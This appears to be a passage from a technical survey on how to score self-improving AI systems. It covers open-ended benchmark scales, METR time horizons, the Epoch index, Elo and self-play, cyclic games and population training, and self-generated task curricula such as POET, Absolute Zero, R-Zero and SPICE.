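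They also keep cost separate from quality. In their data, a score combining the two mostly ranked models by price, and its rank correlation with human ratings was −0.35 for the later ALE-Bench models.

### Measuring the share of the gap closed

A designer can instead set the top of the scale at the best possible result and measure how much of the distance to it a system has covered. This score has a maximum, but it leaves room for improvement as long as systems are far from the best result.

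Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, built a scale of this kind for ten tasks in which an agent tries to improve the algorithm that trains a model. The agent has four hours to rewrite the code. The benchmark then runs the code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scores the resulting model with an evaluator that the agent cannot access. The formula has two branches:

up to the baseline: 0.1 × (result − uninformative) / (baseline − uninformative)

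above the baseline: 0.1 + 0.9 × (result − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

An uninformative model, such as one that guesses at random, scores 0. The algorithm supplied with the task scores 0.1, and the optimum scores 1. Agents often produce something worse than the supplied algorithm, and the range from 0 to 0.1 distinguishes results that are slightly worse from complete failures.

The score still depends on the unit of measurement. One task measures perplexity, the exponential of the prediction loss, which has an optimum of 1. A submission that lowered perplexity from 53.4 to 16.2 would seem to have closed 71% of the gap to the optimum. Chi and colleagues first take the logarithm, which converts perplexity back to loss. The loss falls from 3.98 to 2.79, which closes 30% of the distance to zero and gives the submission a score of 0.37.

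Across 290 attempts by six systems, the mean score was 0.166. The best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, about a sixth of the way from the original algorithms to the optimum. More than 40% of the attempts made the algorithm worse.

Averages on this scale can hide the difference between a perfect score on one task and near-zero scores on others. The best single configuration, Opus 5 at medium effort, averaged 0.288, but it scored a perfect 1 on one task and averaged 0.21 on the other nine. Some of the remaining room for improvement is also unreachable, since no model can reach a perplexity of 1 on ordinary text.

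Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, use estimated ceilings instead. Their 26 engineering tasks range from designing an aircraft to speeding up database software, and none has a pass mark. For a task with result r, baseline b and ceiling c,

score = max(0, min(1, (r − b) / (c − b)))

The ceilings do not all mean the same thing:

| Number of tasks | Where the ceiling comes from |
|---|---|
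| 6 | An exact answer, such as every chess puzzle solved |
| 6 | An engineering bound, such as a chip's maximum speed |
| 4 | The best known result plus a margin |
| 8 | A model or reference solution that shows what is attainable |
| 2 | A target chosen by the task's authors |

In a task about concrete buildings, the ceiling is a cost 0.37% below that of the best known design, so an agent that beat that design by 2% would score the same as one that beat it by 0.37%. A ceiling that is too high understates what an agent has achieved. If the baseline is 20 and the ceiling is 120, but the highest achievable result is 70, an agent that reaches 70 scores only 50%.

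Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 54.6%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 44.2%. These scores leave considerable headroom, partly because Cole and colleagues rejected any task on which a leading agent's average over three attempts got two thirds of the way to the ceiling. They caution that the scores only roughly indicate the remaining headroom and are not percentages of human ability.

### Joining many bounded tests

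A collection of bounded tests can supply a scale with no maximum if the tests overlap in difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, combined about 40 benchmarks and 200 models in this way, and their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assigns each model one number for capability and each benchmark two numbers, for difficulty and slope:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

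The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that the Darwin Gödel Machine uses to weight its parents. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point. The fitted values are those that best match all the published results together, so two models can have comparable numbers even if they were never run on the same test. Elo ratings for chess players use a similar formula.

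Suppose an old test has difficulty 0 and a new one has difficulty 4, both with slope 1.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model with capability 3 | 95% | 27% |
| Model with capability 5 | 99% | 73% |

The old test hardly separates the two models, while the new one separates them easily. Models that score well away from 0% and 100% on both tests make it possible to compare results between the two tests.

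The scale has no maximum, but it still needs harder tests as models improve. If a model scored 100% on every benchmark in the collection, the results would not set an upper limit on its capability, so the formula alone could not place it on the scale.

The index's zero and unit are arbitrary, set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In Epoch AI's data from September 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5, with a 90% confidence interval from 159.3 to 165.8. GPT-5.5 Pro was less than a point behind, too close to establish which model was better. The record rose by 6 points a year before reasoning models arrived in September 2024 and by 14 points a year afterward.

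Ho and colleagues suggest using the index to detect AI that speeds up its own development. When the pace of development doubled in simulations, their method reliably detected the change within two to three months. The simulated change was sudden, and a gradual one might be harder to detect.

### Measuring difficulty in human working time

METR's time horizon gives the scale a more familiar unit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

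chance of success = σ(slope × (log horizon − log human time))

This is the index's formula, with the time a task takes a human in place of an abstract difficulty. A model with an eight-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task, a better chance on a two-hour task and a worse one on a 32-hour task.

The term "time horizon" is easy to misread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour task is one that a new employee or contractor could finish in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need less. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do everything people do in two hours.

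When a test saturates, percentage scores bunch up near 100, but time horizon estimates become uncertain. In April 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model could solve some of the hardest tasks, so too few failures remained to show where its ability ended. METR's Joel Becker, who recalled the estimate as about 14.5 hours, told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved it to about eight or 20 hours.

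Longer tasks would restore the upper bound, but people have to do them first. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month off for it. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take over 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

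In November 2026, METR added harder tasks, including more open-ended ones and some that it estimates would take people far longer than the original tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the original tasks had shown time horizons doubling every four months, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

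Models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment, and those are harder to score. Newsroom America describes two of METR's tests of judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Such tests need human judges, and the answers don't convert naturally into a number of hours.

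### What the size of a gap means

Scales like these can rank systems without showing how much better one is than another. In Lee's figures for time horizons, GPT-2 could do tasks that take a person about two seconds, GPT-5.2 reached roughly six hours, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours two months later. The gain in those two months was about as many hours as the entire gain from GPT-2 to GPT-5.2, but it was only one doubling, compared with more than 13 over the earlier period.

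Doublings of the time horizon may not be equal steps either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

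The Epoch index has the same weakness, because its intervals depend on the chosen curve. Replace every capability C with c = e^C and every difficulty D with d = e^D, then rewrite the formula to match, with s as the slope:

σ(s × (C − D)) = c^s / (c^s + d^s)

Three models at 1, 2 and 3 on the first scale are at 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 on the second. The gaps between them are equal on the first scale, but on the second the upper gap is 2.7 times the lower one. No benchmark result can show which spacing is right, because both scales predict the same scores on every test.

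The choice of tests can also affect the trend. Designers write new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, and many of those since 2024 test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do well. Some of the acceleration in the index could come from this change in the mix of tests.

One reply is that trends are often more reliable than the values behind them. If METR had overestimated every horizon by a factor of two, the doubling time would be the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in the human times. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.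 An error that grows with task length could still change the doubling time. For example, the people who attempted the harder tasks may have been more skilled, which the reanalysis could not test.

A stable trend shows steady growth, but explaining what a gap on the scale means in practice requires outside evidence. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that provides some. The researchers randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. With Fable 5, participants needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. The 7.5-point gap between the two models on the Epoch index therefore corresponded to a saving of about three and a half hours on this task, though the same gap might correspond to a larger or smaller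 saving on another task or higher up the scale.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from the index with figures that OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Company work is messier than METR's tasks, so METR may still have measured its own tasks well, but the mismatch shows that people can infer little about a working day from a horizon in hours unless someone has checked it against the work in question.

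## Objectives set by opponents

In self-play, the opponent serves as the test and gets harder to beat as it learns. The reward can therefore remain a simple win, draw or loss as long as both sides keep improving.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a program from DeepMind that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of each game but no human games to learn from. It started with random play and repeated four steps:

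1. A neural network looks at the position, gives each legal move a probability and predicts the result of the game.
2. A search uses these estimates to explore 800 possible continuations, which produces better move probabilities than the network's own.
3. The program plays both sides to the end of the game. A win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.
4. Training adjusts the network to match the search's move probabilities and the actual result. The updated network plays the next games.

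The search looks ahead, so it usually finds better moves than the network does on its own. The network learns to imitate those moves, which gives the next search a better starting point.

In chess, AlphaZero played 44 million training games in nine hours. After four hours it had overtaken Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, and in a 100-game match it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. The reward never went above +1 during training, and its average over both sides was always zero because one side's win was the other's loss. Silver and colleagues could not have told from the rewards alone that AlphaZero was improving, so they needed Stockfish to measure its progress.

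### Why an equal opponent gives the clearest signal

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The ratings of two players predict the expected score of a game between them, with a draw counting as half a win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

For a player rated 400 points above the opponent, the exponent is −1, so the expected score is 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Suppose this player then improves by 10 points.

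| Lead over the opponent | Expected score | Expected score after a 10-point improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 51.4% |
| 400 | 90.9% | 91.4% |
| 800 | 99.01% | 99.06% |

A given improvement is much harder to detect against a weak opponent. If we ignore draws, it takes about 25 times as many games when the learner leads by 800 Elo points as when the players are equal. Training against a much weaker opponent therefore provides almost no learning signal, as Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) note in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. Self-play avoids this by keeping the opponent at about the learner's own level.

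### The limit set by the game

The rules of a game can limit how much a system improves, even when its opponent is also learning. Many experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Two perfect players would then draw every game, and neither could improve.

*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) provides some evidence that strong programs are approaching this limit. When AlphaZero played itself, White, who moves first, scored 51.8% at one second per move and 50.8% at one minute per move. The share of draws also rose with thinking time. The same happened in all nine chess variants the researchers tested, but some left more room for improvement. In Torpedo chess, where pawns can advance two squares at a time throughout the game, White still scored 54.0% at one minute per move.

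Draws also limit how far ahead a perfect player's rating can be. If an opponent draws half its games against perfect play and loses the rest, the perfect player scores 75%, a lead of only 191 points. AlphaZero scored 64% in its unbeaten match against Stockfish, a lead of 100 points.

### Ratings that move without progress

Elo ratings compare players within a pool. Adding 500 points to everyone's rating would leave every prediction unchanged, because the formula uses only differences. After each game, the system adjusts a player's rating:

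new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

K sets the size of the adjustment. If both players have the same K, one gains what the other loses. Suppose a newcomer plays as well as opponents rated 1400 but enters the pool with a rating of 1000. The newcomer scores 50% against them instead of the expected 9%. With K at 20, the newcomer gains about eight points per game at first and the opponents lose as many, even though they play as well as before.

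In *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (2024), the statistician Jeff Sonas examined five years of games and found this kind of drift in the ratings of the International Chess Federation (FIDE). According to FIDE's table, players rated about 1000 should have scored 8% against players rated about 1400, but they scored 19%. The 1,000-point gap between ratings of 1000 and 2000 corresponded to only about 600 points in actual results. Sonas attributes this mainly to newcomers whose first ratings were too low and who then took points from other players.

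FIDE's *New rating regulations come into force* (2024) announced a one-time rating increase for all players rated between 1000 and 2000. Under Sonas's proposal, a player rated 1000 gained about 400 points and one rated 1500 about 200. The change raised the ratings of [about 350,000 players] without any change in how they played.

### Games in which nothing improves

Self-play relies on the assumption that a player that beats the latest version is also better than all the earlier ones. This can fail, as in rock-paper-scissors. If a loop starts with rock and in each round trains a strategy to beat the last one, it produces paper and then scissors, which loses to the original rock.

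| Round | Strategy | Score against the previous strategy | Average score against all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | None yet | 50% |
| 2 | Paper | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | Scissors | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | Rock | 100% | 50% |

Every round produces a clear winner, but after three rounds the loop is back at rock. Elo ratings would hide this cycle if the evaluator rated each new strategy only against its predecessor. Suppose the game is noisy, so that each new strategy beats the previous one in 10 games out of 11. The rating would then rise by 400 points per round, and rock would return in round 4 with 1,200 points more than it had in round 1. If all three strategies played one another, they would get equal ratings.

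Balduzzi and colleagues separate these two kinds of game. In a transitive game, each agent has a single strength, and the difference in strength determines the result:

margin(A, B) = strength(A) − strength(B)

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric, zero-sum game between two players is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic one. In a transitive game, each agent has a rating, and the margin between two agents is the difference between their ratings. Elo's model is similar, but it uses an S-shaped curve to convert that difference into a probability of winning. In a cyclic game, every agent's margins average zero over all opponents, so its advantages over some opponents are balanced by equal disadvantages against others.

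In an invented example with three agents, A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A and C are even. An agent's strength is its average margin over a 50% win rate against all three agents, with games against itself counted as zero. This gives A +10 points, B 0 and C −10.

| Match | Win rate | Margin over 50% | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 80% | +30 | +10 | +20 |
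| B against C | 80% | +30 | +10 | +20 |
| C against A | 50% | 0 | −20 | +20 |

Agent A is the strongest overall, but there is also a cycle in which A has an edge over B, B over C and C over A. Real games usually combine an overall ranking with such cycles, and *A-PSRO* (2023) notes that learning methods often stall in the cyclic part. Cycles are especially common in games with hidden information or simultaneous moves, such as poker and StarCraft.

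### Training against a population

One remedy is to keep the earlier agents and train each new one against a mixture of them. The mixture is usually a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent in the population can beat it on average. If the population contains only rock and paper, the equilibrium puts all its weight on paper, so the next agent learns scissors. Once scissors is added, each of the three gets a weight of one third.

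The method stops at that point because nothing beats an equal mixture of the three, but there may still be something to learn. For example, one set of rock, paper and scissors agents might win their favourable matches 60% of the time, and another set 90% of the time. Equal mixtures of the two sets tie with each other, but the second set does far better against an opponent who always plays rock.

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed training each agent only against those it already beats or ties with. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that plays paper would get better at beating rock and would not train against scissors. Training agents on their weaknesses would instead make rock more like scissors and paper more like rock, until the population had lost its variety.

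They measure that variety with a formula that counts only differences that affect results:

diversity = sum over all pairs of weight(i) × weight(j) × max(0, margin(i, j))

The weights come from the Nash equilibrium. If a win counts as a margin of 1, rock-paper-scissors has three winning pairs, each contributing 1/3 × 1/3 × 1, for a diversity of 1/3. Adding a second copy of scissors doesn't change the diversity, because the two copies split the weight that one would have. An agent that loses to everyone in a new way also adds nothing, because its weight is zero. If one agent beats all the others, the diversity is zero.

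Balduzzi and colleagues tested the method on Colonel Blotto, in which two players each divide 10 coins among three areas, and whoever has more coins in an area wins it. The split 1-5-4 beats 5-4-1, 4-1-5 beats 1-5-4, and 5-4-1 beats 4-1-5, so no split is best. Training on strengths produced better populations than the other methods in both Blotto and a related game, while the final agent from self-play did worst. Much of self-play's weakness came from discarding old agents, since it slightly outperformed two of the population methods when the researchers kept every agent it had produced in Blotto.

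Populations have drawbacks too. The number of pairings grows with the square of the population's size, and the comparison between methods left out the computation needed to play them. Training agents on their strengths can also fill a population with narrow specialists if every agent has some flaw that only one opponent exploits.

### Digital Red Queen

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) applied a simple version of this idea to programs written by a language model. The name refers to a hypothesis in biology that species must keep evolving just to keep up with other evolving species. The programs, called warriors, compete in Core War, a 1984 game in which two or more warriors share the memory of a simulated computer and try to make one another crash. A warrior can overwrite any part of the memory, including its opponents' code and its own.

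Each run starts with one human-written warrior. In every round, GPT-4.1 mini writes and modifies programs to find one that does well against all previous champions. The search keeps the best program for each combination of memory use and number of parallel processes, so that unusual designs survive. The winner joins the opponents for the next round.

The score rewards warriors for surviving and for eliminating others. In a battle between N warriors, N points are spread evenly over time, and the warriors still running at each moment share the points for that moment. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, it gets 0.5 points and the survivor gets 1.5. The maximum score in a two-warrior battle is 2, regardless of how many rounds of evolution came before it.

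As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues evolved a specialist against each of 294 human warriors. Together, the specialists beat or tied with 96.3% of the human warriors, but the average specialist beat or tied with only 27.9%. They then ran the full method from 96 starting warriors and tested the champions one-on-one against 317 human warriors. On average, champions from later rounds beat or tied with more of them. This is better evidence of improvement than the scores within the runs, because the human warriors did not change.

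Using up to ten earlier champions as opponents in each round, instead of only the latest, also reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors triplets (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) by 77%.

Champions from different runs became more alike in their results against the human-written warriors, while the variation in their source code stayed about the same. Kumar and colleagues compare this convergence to the separate evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. The effect was weak and appeared only in statistics over many runs. Extrapolating the trend, they estimate that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

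Behaviour also changed more slowly as each run went on, partly because of the design. A new champion is half the opposition when there is one earlier champion, but only a twentieth when there are 19. Keeping every old opponent prevents cycles, but it also makes the target change less and less. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence that Core War has a best all-round strategy, and the experiment doesn't show whether improvement would continue indefinitely.

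### Tournaments for tasks without a correct answer

Many tasks, such as planning a trip, have better and worse answers but no test that can mark an answer correct. Developers often have a language model score such work, but as the agent improves, its attempts all get similar scores. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that scores for attempts at the same task could bunch between 0.8 and 0.9, and that random variation in the judge's scores was about as large as the differences between attempts.

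A common training method makes this worse by subtracting the group's average score from each attempt's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0.84, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.86 then produce exactly the same training signal as scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, so random differences count as much as real ones.

ArenaRL replaces the scores with a tournament. The judge compares two attempts at a time, once in each order, because language models can favour whichever answer comes first. The tournament ranks the N attempts from 0 for the best to N − 1 for the worst, and each receives

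reward = 1 − rank / (N − 1)

With eight attempts, the best scores 1, the second-best 0.86 and the last 0. Zhang and colleagues compared five tournament formats by how often the trained agent's travel plans beat a fixed set of reference plans.

| Format | Pairs compared for eight attempts | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each attempt against one reference attempt | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system, pairing attempts with equal records | 12 | 28.3% |
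| Double elimination | 14 | 30.2% |
| Single elimination with seeding | 14 | 32.5% |
| Every attempt against every other | 28 | 32.9% |

Seeding keeps the best attempts apart in the early rounds, and it took half as many comparisons as a full tournament to achieve nearly the same result. In the main experiment, ArenaRL reached a win rate of 41.8%, compared with 16.4% and 17.2% for two methods that scored each attempt separately. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the tournament, because ArenaRL's judge also examined the agent's reasoning and tool use, while the judges for the other two methods saw only the final answers.

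Ranking doesn't remove noise by itself. Eight equally good attempts still receive rewards spread from 0 to 1, so the method depends on the judge comparing attempts more reliably than it scores them. The average reward is also always 0.5, whether the attempts are all poor or all excellent. Like AlphaZero's self-play results, the rewards can guide training but can't show absolute progress, which was measured against the fixed reference plans.

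### When the opponent is too strong

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran into both problems in *QUEST* while training agents that search the web and write reports. They first had a judge mark each criterion as not satisfied, partly satisfied or satisfied. The total score was nearly the maximum in about half the cases, so it hardly distinguished good reports from poor ones.

They then compared each of the agent's reports with one by a stronger teacher model and recorded a win, tie or loss. The agent lost almost every time, so the score fell to nearly zero and again gave no guidance. Under the Elo model, results are equally uninformative when the opponent is much stronger or much weaker than the agent.

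Their solution kept the teacher's report but recorded how close the agent came. The judge reads both reports together and gives each a score, and then

relative score = agent's score / (agent's score + teacher's score)

If the agent gets 0.72 and the teacher 0.80, the relative score is 0.474. If the agent improves to 0.76, it rises to 0.487. Xie and colleagues divide the relative scores into five reward levels, so although both reports would count as losses, the first earns a reward of 0.5 and the second 0.75. Any report at least as good as the teacher's earns the full reward, so once the agent catches up, it again has no higher reward to earn until somebody finds a better teacher. The trials were preliminary and did not include a controlled comparison of the three methods.

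### Old opponents as anchors

Designers can measure progress in a changing pool by freezing some opponents as anchors, which keeps scores comparable. Silver and colleagues did this when they tied AlphaZero's ratings to Stockfish's published rating. If a new agent beats a frozen opponent more often than its predecessor did under the same conditions, it has improved against that opponent, even if the rest of the pool has changed.

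A frozen opponent eventually becomes too weak to show which newer agents are better, so a designer needs several frozen opponents with different skill levels and styles of play. If they are all earlier versions from the same training loop, they may all miss the same strategy, and an agent could beat every one of them while remaining vulnerable to it.

Balduzzi and colleagues point out that an agent that looks useless may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. In a pool with only rock and paper, rock never beats paper, so a designer might delete it. If scissors then appears, the pool has lost the one strategy that beats it. No number of extra games between rock and paper would have revealed this danger. Self-play likewise failed to expose the weakness in strong Go programs that amateurs could learn to exploit.

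## Objectives built from self-generated tasks

A learning opponent supplies harder tests only in competitive settings. In other settings, a self-improving system can extend its objective by inventing its own tasks. It writes a problem, tries to solve it, learns from the result and writes another. The score for each task can be just right or wrong, as long as the system keeps finding tasks that it can solve sometimes but not always.

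### Why tasks should be neither trivial nor impossible

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, use a simple measure of how much an agent can learn from a task. If p is the agent's success rate on it, then

learnability = p × (1 − p)

| Success rate p | Calculation | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 × 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 × 0 | 0 |

Here p is the chance that an attempt gives the agent a success to learn from, and 1 − p is how much the agent could still improve. Their product, p(1 − p), is also the variance of a single pass-or-fail result.

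Training methods that subtract the group's average score lead to the same conclusion. If all eight attempts at a task fail, or all eight succeed, every score equals the average and training has nothing to reinforce. If four succeed, each success scores half a point above the average and each failure half a point below.

Learnability, the reward, never exceeds 0.25 however good the agent becomes, but the tasks needed to reach that maximum can keep getting harder. When the agent's success rate on a task rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the task's learnability falls from 0.25 to 0.09, and the system has to find a harder task to get back to 0.25.

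Rutherford and colleagues tested the agent on 5,000 random levels of a simulated world, kept the 1,000 most learnable and drew half of its training levels from those. This beat earlier methods in four sets of navigation and grid-world tasks. Those methods selected levels with a large gap between the agent's performance and the best possible, but they could only estimate the gap. In a robot navigation test, the estimates were poor guides to learnability, so agents spent much of their training on levels they had already mastered. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) also chooses levels by learnability, measured as p(1 − p).

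The formula can give misleading scores. An agent that solves a task 5% of the time has a 66% chance of failing eight times in a row, which would make the task look impossible. Guessing a coin toss always has a success rate of 0.5, so it gets the maximum learnability score even though there is nothing to learn. Some systems therefore reward learning progress, the recent change in the success rate, which stays near zero for coin tosses.

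### Novelty search

The idea that a search should do more than chase a fixed goal is older than language models. In 2008 Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed novelty search, which ignores the goal and selects candidates that behave differently from earlier ones:

novelty = average distance to the k most similar behaviours seen so far

A well-known test of novelty search uses a robot in a maze. If the score is the robot's distance from the exit, the search favours robots that drive into a dead end near the exit, because the real route first leads away from it. In a hard maze, searching by distance found the exit in three of 40 runs, and novelty search found it in 39.

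An objective is deceptive if pursuing it leads a search away from the goal, and Lehman and Stanley argue that ambitious objectives usually are. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of microwave ovens, which came from research on radar. Someone who funded only work on better ovens would not have paid for the radar research.

However, novelty search succeeded partly because the maze was enclosed. The walls limited where a robot could end up, so one that kept reaching new places eventually had to reach the exit. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, robots could keep reaching new places by wandering into the empty space outside, and the search rarely found the exit.

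### POET's paired environments and agents

POET, which Uber AI Labs introduced in 2019, combined novelty with a limit on difficulty. It evolved obstacle courses together with the two-legged walkers that crossed them, starting from a single easy course:

1. POET makes random changes to courses whose walkers already do well.
2. It discards new courses that are too easy or too hard for the existing walkers, and keeps the most novel of the rest.
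3. Each walker trains on its own course.
4. From time to time, POET tries walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

When the population is full, POET moves the oldest course to an archive, which it still checks to avoid generating the same course again.

The 2020 version needed a way to measure novelty that did not rely on a list of obstacle types. Wang and colleagues compared courses by how they rank the walkers. Suppose three walkers rank first, second and third on flat ground, which gives the values 0.5, 0 and −0.5. On a slightly rougher course all three are slower but finish in the same order, so the distance between the two courses is zero. On a course full of tree stumps, a walker that wastes energy by lifting one leg high goes from last to first, and the order reverses:

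distance = √((0.5 + 0.5)² + 0² + (−0.5 − 0.5)²) = 1.41

The stumps therefore count as a new kind of challenge.

The researchers measured progress by counting new environments created and solved. A course counts if it was neither too easy nor too hard for every walker produced so far, including archived ones, and if POET later solved it. Small variations on old courses usually don't count, because some existing walker can already cross them, and neither do impossible courses.

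The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds. The system described courses with a few numbers, such as stump height and gap width, and was running out of new combinations. The enhanced version drew its terrain with small neural networks that could grow more complex, and its count was still rising almost steadily when the runs ended at 60,000 rounds. Each run took about 12 days on 750 processor cores.

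POET's indirect route also seems to have been necessary. Wang and colleagues took courses that POET had solved early, midway and late in its runs, and gave other methods the same amount of computation to solve them. Training directly on a course, or on versions that gradually got harder starting from flat ground, worked for many early courses but did much worse on later ones. The researchers still expect the count to flatten eventually, because such a walker can physically cross only a limited range of obstacle courses.

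### Absolute Zero

Language models made it possible to invent tasks in the much wider space of computer programs. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both writes and solves the tasks, and Python checks the answers. Suppose the model writes a program that sorts a list and returns the second number. Given the input [5, 2, 9], the program returns 5. This yields three kinds of task: predict the output, find an input that produces 5, or work out the program from several input-output examples.

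A round of training goes as follows:

1. The model looks at a few earlier tasks and proposes one that differs from them.
2. Python runs the program. The system rejects it if it crashes, uses a forbidden package or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise the output becomes part of the task.
3. The model tries to solve the task several times.
4. Python checks each answer. A correct one earns the solver 1, a wrong one −0.5 and a badly formatted one −1.
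5. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver always fails or always succeeds.
6. Training updates the model on both roles.

Running each program twice removes many tasks that depend on chance, though a program that tosses a coin would still pass half the time.

The average score of a 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in code rose from 40.2% to 50.4% across coding and mathematics benchmarks. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on tasks collected by people. Its mathematics score rose by 15.2 points, although it had practised only on programs. "Zero" refers only to this stage of training, since the model had already learned from a large amount of human text and code.

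Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. On tests similar to the training tasks, the smallest model levelled off, while the other two were still improving after 200 training steps. The space of programs was the same for all three, so the plateau probably came from the smallest model itself.

### R-Zero and the cost of marking one's own work

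Most questions don't come with a program that can check the answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, replaced the checker with a vote. They made two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. Each round has two phases:

1. The Challenger writes questions and the Solver answers each one ten times. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the Challenger earns 1 − 2|p − ½|, minus a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch.
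2. The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree and treats the most common answer as correct. The Solver earns 1 for matching it and 0 otherwise.

The questions got harder each round. The first-round Solver correctly answered 59% of the first round's questions, 53% of the second's and 47% of the third's, as graded by GPT-4o. But the labels got worse, because a majority vote is less reliable on hard questions. The system also selects questions on which the Solver's answers vary, and some of those are ambiguous rather than hard.

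Huang and colleagues tracked a 4-billion-parameter model over four rounds and compared the two-copy system with one in which a single model plays both roles.

| Round | Two copies: mathematics score | Two copies: correct labels | One model: mathematics score | One model: correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1% | 71.0% | 47.3% | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 56.2% | 47.0% | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1% | 48.8% | 45.6% | 32.6% |
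| 4 | 46.5% | 42.2% | 43.9% | 33.8% |

The untrained model had scored about 43%, so most of the overall gain came in the first round, and the fourth round reversed much of it. The label figures depend on the marker, but the decline was similar with GPT-4o as the marker, at 79%, 69% and 63% for the first three rounds.

Bad labels can only partly explain the decline. A model with 0.6 billion parameters began to get worse after the first round, when about 71% of its labels were correct. The larger model was still improving with 49% correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training on a model's own output also reduces its variety and amplifies its biases.

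### Questions drawn from documents

In Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, the answers come from outside the model. A Challenger reads a passage from one of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer is in the text. A Reasoner, which is the same model without the passage, has to answer it. The Reasoner earns 1 for matching the document's answer. The Challenger earns the most when half of eight attempts succeed:

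reward = exp( −(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² / 0.02 )

Early in training, the Challenger used a passage about the solar system to generate a question asking for the Moon's diameter. Later, it used the same passage to generate a question asking how far away an alien planet's star must be for the planet's moon to cover the star exactly in an eclipse.

The three systems reward the question writer quite differently:

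| Success rate | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | SPICE |
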